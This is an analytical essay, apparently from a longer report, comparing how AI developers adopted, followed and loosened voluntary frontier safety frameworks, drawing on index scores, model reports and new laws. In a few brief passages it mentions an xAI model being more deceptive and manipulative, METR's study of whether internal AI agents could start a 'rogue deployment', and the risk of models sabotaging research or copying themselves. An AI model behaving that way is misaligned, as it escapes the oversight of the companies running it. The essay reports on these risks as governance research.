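The July signatories' two extra months probably don't explain their lead, since both 2023 groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. Apple had only five months, so its score is weaker evidence. A July signature might also show only that officials approached the leading developers first, since the White House secured the commitments in rounds.

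The order of signing overlaps almost completely with membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed the commitments in the first round and took the top six places, averaging 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 for the other ten companies. Inflection AI, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average and level with the lowest scores in that group. One company isn't enough to show whether early signing or membership matters more, and Inflection's score is hard to interpret because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

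Membership itself added few points to the companies' scores. Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 indicators largely because of membership, and that indicator accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Most of the gap probably comes from other things the members have in common, such as the money to build leading models and staff who write about safety.

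Ten of the sixteen companies later signed the Seoul commitments, so we can also group them by when they published a safety framework. The first three to publish average 80 per cent, the five that published at the deadline (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere) average 60, and the two signatories that did not publish (IBM and Inflection AI) average 45. The two-stage model predicts this order. However, the evidence ends in December 2024, before any of the five had published a framework, so the frameworks can't have caused the difference. The companies that would publish at the deadline were already disclosing less. Whether a company published was still an imperfect guide to its earlier practice, since IBM, which did not publish, outscored Nvidia and Cohere, which did.

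### Disclosure and conduct

A low score on this scale does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without leaving evidence that Wang and colleagues could count. The problem is clearest for security, where most of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. They also point out that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

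A high score may not mean much either. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other actions undermined it. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

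The scores therefore measure both what firms did and how willing they were to write about it. This probably favours the first three, which publish a great deal of research, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every risk named in the commitments. They were also the only firms with agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models, a step that required more than good publicity.

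### Reports on new models

A missing safety report is easier to interpret than a missing description of security, because a company either publishes the report with the model or doesn't. Three well-known lapses happened in 2025, and the first three adopters were responsible for two of them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card, a short report on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, its equivalent of a model card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In July xAI released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a model card and published one about six weeks later.

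OpenAI's defence of leaving GPT-4.1 unreported depends on how we define the frontier. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. Read literally, they probably cover GPT-4.1. If the frontier instead moves with each new release, OpenAI was within its rights, but then a company can leave a widely used model unreported whenever it has a stronger one.

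The lapses don't distinguish early from late adopters. Google and xAI both released a flagship model before reporting on it, although xAI took twice as long to report. Of the three companies, only OpenAI published no report, but the model was not its strongest.

The evidence on the other deadline adopters is thin. In July 2025, within five months of the deadline, Amazon published an assessment of its Nova Premier model, as its framework had promised. The assessment covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release. For Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere, the best systematic comparison is still the one by Wang and colleagues, which predates their frameworks. Amazon and Meta received credit in it for reporting safety evaluations of their leading models, but these three firms did not. Microsoft and Nvidia did receive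 a point for reporting on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. G42 never signed the White House commitments, so it has no score.

The lack of published results from these companies does not necessarily mean they broke their promises. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models that OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed, and Cohere's framework focuses on risks to business customers, so a report on biological weapons would not be relevant to it. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a company ran the tests.

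### Who has declared a threshold reached

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected what each company had published about its current flagship model. The table gives the verdicts of the five companies with frameworks. It also lists the outside organizations that tested the models before release.

| Company | Model | Company's verdict under its own framework | Outside testers named |
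|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs at least third-level safeguards for chemical and biological risk; below the next threshold | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity; below Critical | Five, including the US and UK government institutes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reached an early-warning level in cybersecurity; below every full threshold | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
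| Meta | Muse Spark | "High risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards; "moderate or lower" after them | Eight, including Apollo Research and Irregular |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | No risk level assigned | None |

Anthropic first acted on a threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. When it published its framework, it said these requirements might take effect within a year or two, and they took effect after 20 months. The safeguards included tighter security around the model's weights and filters on dangerous questions about weapons, which cost money and annoy some legitimate users. This is good evidence of substantive adoption, although Anthropic assessed its own model.

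OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, in September 2026, tested its promise to apply safeguards during development as well as at release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Some of the work had evidently been going on under weaker controls. When OpenAI began releasing the model in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This can accurately be read both as a promise kept even though it meant pausing work and as a safeguard that arrived after the capability it was meant to contain.

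Meta appears to be the only deadline adopter that has declared a threshold reached. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the model it launched in April 2026, identified elevated risks before mitigations. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on another version of the model, gave a similar assessment. In July, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) kept the high-risk rating for chemistry and biology and added that Meta could not rule out the same rating for cybersecurity. Meta released the model after adding safeguards that, by its own assessment, brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower".

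Meta's caution on cybersecurity counts in its favour. In its own tests, Muse Spark 1.1 was well behind the leading models on the hardest tasks. The model succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time in a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. A company that wanted to avoid the subject could have used those figures to argue that it was nowhere near a threshold. The security firm Irregular, which tested the earlier Muse Spark for *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, likewise found that the model had solid basic knowledge but could not carry out full attacks.

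However, a declaration that doesn't stop a release is easier to make than one that does. Meta chose the safeguards, tested them and decided that they were sufficient. It reported that the model refused 97.7 per cent of requests in one set of dangerous biology questions, compared with 69.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. It withheld the full list of safeguards to avoid weakening them, which is reasonable, but outsiders must therefore take Meta's word for the most important step. Meta also made these findings under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced the document it had published at the deadline, so they don't directly test its original promises.

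Meta has also claimed to have held a model back. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He was using the delay as evidence that companies can restrain themselves, so he had a reason to emphasize safety over any other cause. If the account is accurate, a deadline adopter has accepted the kind of commercial cost that, under the two-stage model, we would expect mainly from early adopters.

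xAI's record is weaker. In its report on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, it published results on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and disclosed that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. That was candid, but according to the Future of Life Institute the report assigned no risk level, and reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about release.

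It is still hard to show that xAI broke its framework, because the framework mostly lists measures that the company "may" use. A company that promises little will look more compliant than one that promises a lot and falls slightly short. Any breaches by Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to identify, partly because those companies wrote down more commitments.

### Letting outsiders in

Firms that adopted frameworks earlier did not consistently name more outside testers. Meta named more than any of the first three adopters, although several were biological security consultants who helped it design and interpret its own tests. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of Muse Spark had finished before the model went into broad internal use. OpenAI said its outside tests had finished after broad internal use began. The timing matters if a model could cause harm inside the company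 before anyone outside has examined it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself.

None of the nine companies in the index had commissioned an independent review of its dangerous-capability tests. None had run a trial with human subjects to measure how much its current flagship model helped people do something dangerous. Anthropic, the company with the longest-standing framework, had run two such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but didn't repeat them for Opus 4.7, which is, if anything, a step back.

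METR had deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

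The first three adopters and one deadline adopter took part. We can't count the absence of the others against them, because METR let companies withdraw silently until they had approved the use of their private information. A missing company may have left halfway, declined at the start or never been invited. METR lists Amazon as a past partner in pilot risk assessments, and xAI among the companies that have given it access to models. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the participants, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Taking part therefore shows that a company was willing to be examined, but little about how it compared with the others.

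### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute combined much of this evidence into grades. It collected material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, from A (4 points) to F (0 points), in the domains they knew. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

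| Company | Group | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First three | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | First three | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | First three | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | Deadline adopter | D+ | C- | D- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
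| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | Non-publishing signatory | F | D- | C- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | F | D- | C- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | Deadline adopter | D- | D | F | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | D- | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Non-publishing signatory | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The risk assessment column is the most useful because reviewers graded tests that companies had carried out on their current models. The grades roughly follow the order of adoption. The first three adopters received the same grade, Meta was a full grade lower, xAI was lower still, and companies without a framework failed.

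The organization behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. These views may have lowered everyone's grades. They could also favour companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe, as the leaders of the first three often do. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalized companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add the safety controls. The index also shares the main weakness of the White House scores, because it relies mostly on public documents.

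Signing in Seoul without publishing a framework made no visible difference. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but did not publish one, average 0.61, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed, average 0.67.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta and xAI both published their first frameworks at the deadline, and both were competing to build leading models. If the date of adoption largely determined conduct, they should have behaved similarly afterwards. In the previous edition of the index, from late 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. By the summer of 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh.

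Some of xAI's fall is unrelated to its framework. Its letter grades match or beat Z.ai's in every domain except current harms, where the Future of Life Institute had just added indicators on major safety incidents and military work. The reviewers gave xAI an F there, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of others, including children. A framework for biological weapons and cyberattacks would not have prevented these serious harms. xAI also failed to answer the survey, for the first time since the index began, so the reviewers had less to give it credit for.

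The other differences between Meta and xAI do concern the work that frameworks are supposed to govern. Meta tested Muse Spark more widely, hired outsiders and published long reports. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its tests did not cover automated AI research. xAI has had a published framework for well over a year but has still not fully organized the company around it. Among the companies with enough evidence to judge, xAI comes closest to decoupling its policy from its practice.

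Leadership may explain the difference. The reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. They also noted that xAI was largely silent on policy, although Elon Musk personally supports regulation. Musk has warned about AI for years, so a leader's stated beliefs are evidently not enough. It matters more whether somebody with authority hires staff to do the tests and gives them time to finish before a release.

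### Capability and size

Among companies with comparable models, early adopters still score higher on the index. Of the five companies that SaferAI counted as having the most capable models, the three early adopters average 2.32 and the two deadline adopters, Meta and xAI, average 0.99. With only five companies, the early adopters would take the top three places by chance one time in ten. Meta's own tests also suggest that its models trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic in some dangerous skills, so capability is not equal even among these five.

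The timing of a firm's threshold declarations is much more closely related to how capable its models are than to when it adopted a framework. Meta made its first declaration about 14 months after publishing its framework, while Anthropic took 20, most likely because Meta's models reached dangerous capabilities sooner after publication. A company like Cohere may never have to make one, so its lack of a declaration is no worse a sign than Anthropic's was in 2024.

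Size alone explains little about whether a company kept its promises. Apple is far larger than Anthropic but scored 13 per cent on the White House commitments, against Anthropic's 80. Money does help a company that has decided to act, since it pays for outside testers, trials and security staff. This may be why Meta could improve so quickly once its leaders wanted it to, and why a small company with the same intentions might achieve little. It also means that Meta's record depends on a decision that new leaders could reverse.

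## How each group revised its framework after publishing

New leaders can stop following a framework or rewrite it, and a rewrite leaves outsiders a better record. All of the first three adopters have loosened their frameworks since first publishing them, and so has xAI. The revisions therefore do not show that early adopters kept their promises longer than deadline adopters did, as they should have if they were the sincere ones.

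| Company | Group | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First three | 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026), 3.3 (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | First three | Beta (December 2023), version 2 (April 2025), a rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | First three | First version (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (by December 2025) |
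| xAI | Deadline adopter | Draft (February 2025), final text (August 2025) |
| Meta | Deadline adopter | First version (February 2025), replaced by July 2026 |
| Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Interim and deadline adopters | One version each, with no known revision by December 2025 |

METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, also lists an undated version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

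### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training had one narrow exception, for an extreme emergency such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how the exception grew. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's change log doesn't include this among the most notable changes in that version.

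In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the general pledge. It still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. It makes no promise to stop in a close race against careless competitors, though it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so.

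Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's revision as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors lagged. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It has kept the safeguards already in place. The ones it turned into recommendations for the whole industry were future ones, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights.

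The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That was equally true in September 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors, but Anthropic explained in the accompanying announcement that two of its expectations had since failed. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would provide clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

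Anthropic's point about evidence is credible, because OpenAI and Meta have also acted when they could not rule out that their models had reached a threshold, though they had no proof. Its point about competitors is weaker. Williams and Freund observe that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. Anthropic may be right that nobody would have followed, but it says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before having to act on it.

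Williams and Freund also report an incentive problem under the old policy, since a company that must stop at a threshold has a reason not to notice reaching it. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The incentive problem was becoming a practical one by 10 February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

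A sceptic would say that Anthropic relaxed its limits as its models approached them. In its favour, Anthropic published a report that same day on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, keeping a promise it had made outside the policy. In version 3.0 it also commits to publishing a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, but it no longer promises to keep that risk at an acceptable level whatever competitors do.

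Whether this broke a promise depends on whose account of the promise we use. The policy's text had contained a way out of the commitment since October 2024. But in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If he is right, some staff sincerely believed the promise was stricter than the one the company had written down. Williams and Freund had always thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest retreat to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept. That preference is reasonable, but it implies that the original pledge was worth less than many readers had thought.

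### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework in April 2025, when it believed its models would soon be capable of serious harm. It promoted the new version as having stronger requirements for reducing the most severe risks. But it stopped tracking persuasion, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for research. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

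Other parts of OpenAI's revision look like learning. OpenAI acknowledged that its new internal reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The two-stage model would not lead us to expect an early adopter to borrow from a deadline adopter like Meta, which had published only that February. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and much better on the risk of misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that OpenAI said little about how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

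OpenAI promised to halt further development of models at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026, when Astra was possibly at that level, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It kept its largest planned training run on hold, along with many research workloads that did not yet meet a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

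OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra that month. It could defend this on the grounds that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level. When it confirmed the level in September, its promise required a settled Critical standard, but only weeks earlier it had announced that it was still rewriting the document where that standard belongs. The halt may have been as complete as OpenAI intended in 2025, but outsiders could not check this because the published text gave them no standard to use.

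### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind, an early adopter, and xAI, a deadline adopter, changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording.

| Company | Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
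| Google DeepMind | Updating the argument that a model is safe | The company "will" update it | The company "may" update it if it thinks this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Competitors | No provision | May justify release by comparing its added risk with competitors' |
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | May give vetted testers fuller versions of its publications |
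| xAI | Telling law enforcement | Immediately | "May notify" |

Both companies replaced checkable statements with ones that leave the decision to them, and neither explained why. Google DeepMind's original framework was firmer, and the company backed away from more of its details, but the framework still covers a wider range of risks than any other.

xAI's retreat has the more awkward timing. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's limits, and in August it left those thresholds out of the final version. xAI still describes quantitative measures that it "may" use, which is presumably why METR counts it among the companies with thresholds. The draft limits may have been badly chosen, since a high score on a test need not make a model dangerous in practice. If so, xAI could have explained this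 and set better ones.

### Meta's replacement and the unrevised texts

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The threshold applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model might not have reached it if a competitor's was equally dangerous. Meta's conduct improved under the replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, though Meta's change of leadership is a more likely cause than the new text.

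Seven of the twelve companies have no known revision, and it is hard to tell why. By December 2025 Magic's policy was 17 months old, while Anthropic had published four versions in little more than two years. All twelve companies had said they would update their policies over time, and Microsoft had promised a review every six months, but a company may review its policy without changing it or announcing the review. A framework may stay the same because the company follows it without difficulty, because its models are too weak to raise any difficulty, or because nobody has reviewed it since the Paris summit.

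Anthropic's first revision shows the kind of changes that tend to come from using a framework. After a year, the company admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also promised a safety margin that its methods could not measure. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced its teams to choose frequent tests over better ones. This loosened the framework, but Anthropic could have found the problem only by trying to keep the original schedule.

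A leading developer that never revises its framework should therefore worry us more than a small company that doesn't. Evidence that a company uses its framework would show more than the date of its last revision. Amazon provided such evidence when it published its assessment of Nova Premier. G42 promised yearly outside audits and Naver promised tests every three months, so either could show that it was using its unrevised framework by publishing a summary of an audit or test.

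### Learning, competition and public approval

Learning from experience explains some of the changes well, especially Anthropic's longer test interval. Learning should also lead to stricter rules about as readily as to looser ones, and Anthropic has made some of its rules stricter. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Learning doesn't explain the clauses about competitors well, because nobody needed experience with a framework to know that competitors might be careless.

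Competition better explains the exit clauses. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had one by the end of that year. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an Anthropic executive's remark in TIME that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had hoped in 2023 for a race to the top. Its policy did help to spread frameworks, but the companies that adopted them later copied the exit clause too.

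The remaining explanation is that companies had less to gain from the public credit for having a framework. Publishing one in 2023 set Anthropic apart, but by 2026 twelve companies had one, and the governments that had asked for them were talking about growth. Anthropic lists an anti-regulatory political climate among its reasons for restructuring its policy. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with a vague phrase, which also fits this explanation because the change saved no money and gave no advantage over competitors. But a company that reorganizes often might make the same change to avoid updating the names.

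The two-stage model predicts that loss of credit should matter most to late adopters. We can barely test this, since xAI is the only deadline adopter with a documented retreat in its text. Its promises lasted six months, against 29 for Anthropic's pause pledge, but xAI had called its text a draft, and Anthropic had widened its exception after 13 months. Early adopters also had stronger models, so their promises became harder to keep sooner. The Future of Life Institute noted a general retreat from pause pledges among leading companies. We would expect this if sincerity made little difference once promises became hard to keep, but also if sincere companies had promised more than a single company could deliver.

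How openly a company explains weakening its framework may be a better sign of sincerity than when it adopted the framework. Anthropic explained its reasons for version 3.0 at length, and OpenAI gave some reasons for dropping persuasion. Google DeepMind and xAI did not explain the changes that Stelling and colleagues found. By that standard, the early adopters differ among themselves.

### What the law now requires

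In 2023, a company could withdraw its framework at any time. Three sets of rules have since given some developers legal reasons to have one.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce those duties since August 2026. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The public may therefore see less of the framework than the AI Office does.

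California's Senate Bill 53 is more public. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, which must also cover models that they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

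Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a new document in response. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced its own on 28 May, which it said addressed the requirements of California's law and the EU code. Both companies kept their original frameworks. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and OpenAI describes its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, with practices that go beyond the law.

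The legal documents can restore risks that a company had removed from its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking 13 months earlier. It also covers nuclear and radiological weapons again, in a wider category with chemical and biological ones. A company will find it harder to drop a risk when a regulator has chosen the list.

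### Practice or paperwork

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. If a rule like California's had applied in 2024, Anthropic could have been fined for finishing its tests three days after a deadline it had set itself. A competitor that had promised to test "periodically" could have waited a year without risk. Any company's lawyers would see the advantage of removing specific deadlines. Keeping the voluntary framework separate from the legal one may also reduce a company's legal risk, if courts decide that only the legal one is enforceable.

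The fine is also small compared with the cost of keeping some promises. If keeping a security commitment cost $100 million and breaking it brought ten $1 million fines, the fines alone would not persuade the company to comply. The law would have to work through publicity, investigations or the fear of stricter rules.

So far, there is little evidence that the new requirements have changed companies' practices. OpenAI presented its legal framework as an explanation of how its safety and security practices correspond to the requirements, which suggests that the law changed its documents more than its work. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI already ran tests and had safeguards. The law should make more difference at a company like xAI, but xAI could easily satisfy California's rule by keeping a framework full of things it "may" do. The EU code handles that problem better because it sets standards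 for the content, such as measurable risk tiers, so the AI Office could reject a vague framework as inadequate. It is unclear whether the office will do so, because the Commission's enforcement powers are still new.

Routine reporting may influence companies more than fines do. Senate Bill 53 also calls for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund think overlap with Anthropic's new risk reports. The quarterly reports are difficult to write without test results. A company that hires specialists to write them may find that the specialists gradually change how it makes decisions, as the budget agency that Tilcsik studied did.

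California's duty falls only on large frontier developers, and the EU's only on providers whose models pose systemic risk. Smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere may never fall into either group, so their frameworks could remain voluntary and unrevised for as long as their models trail the leading ones.
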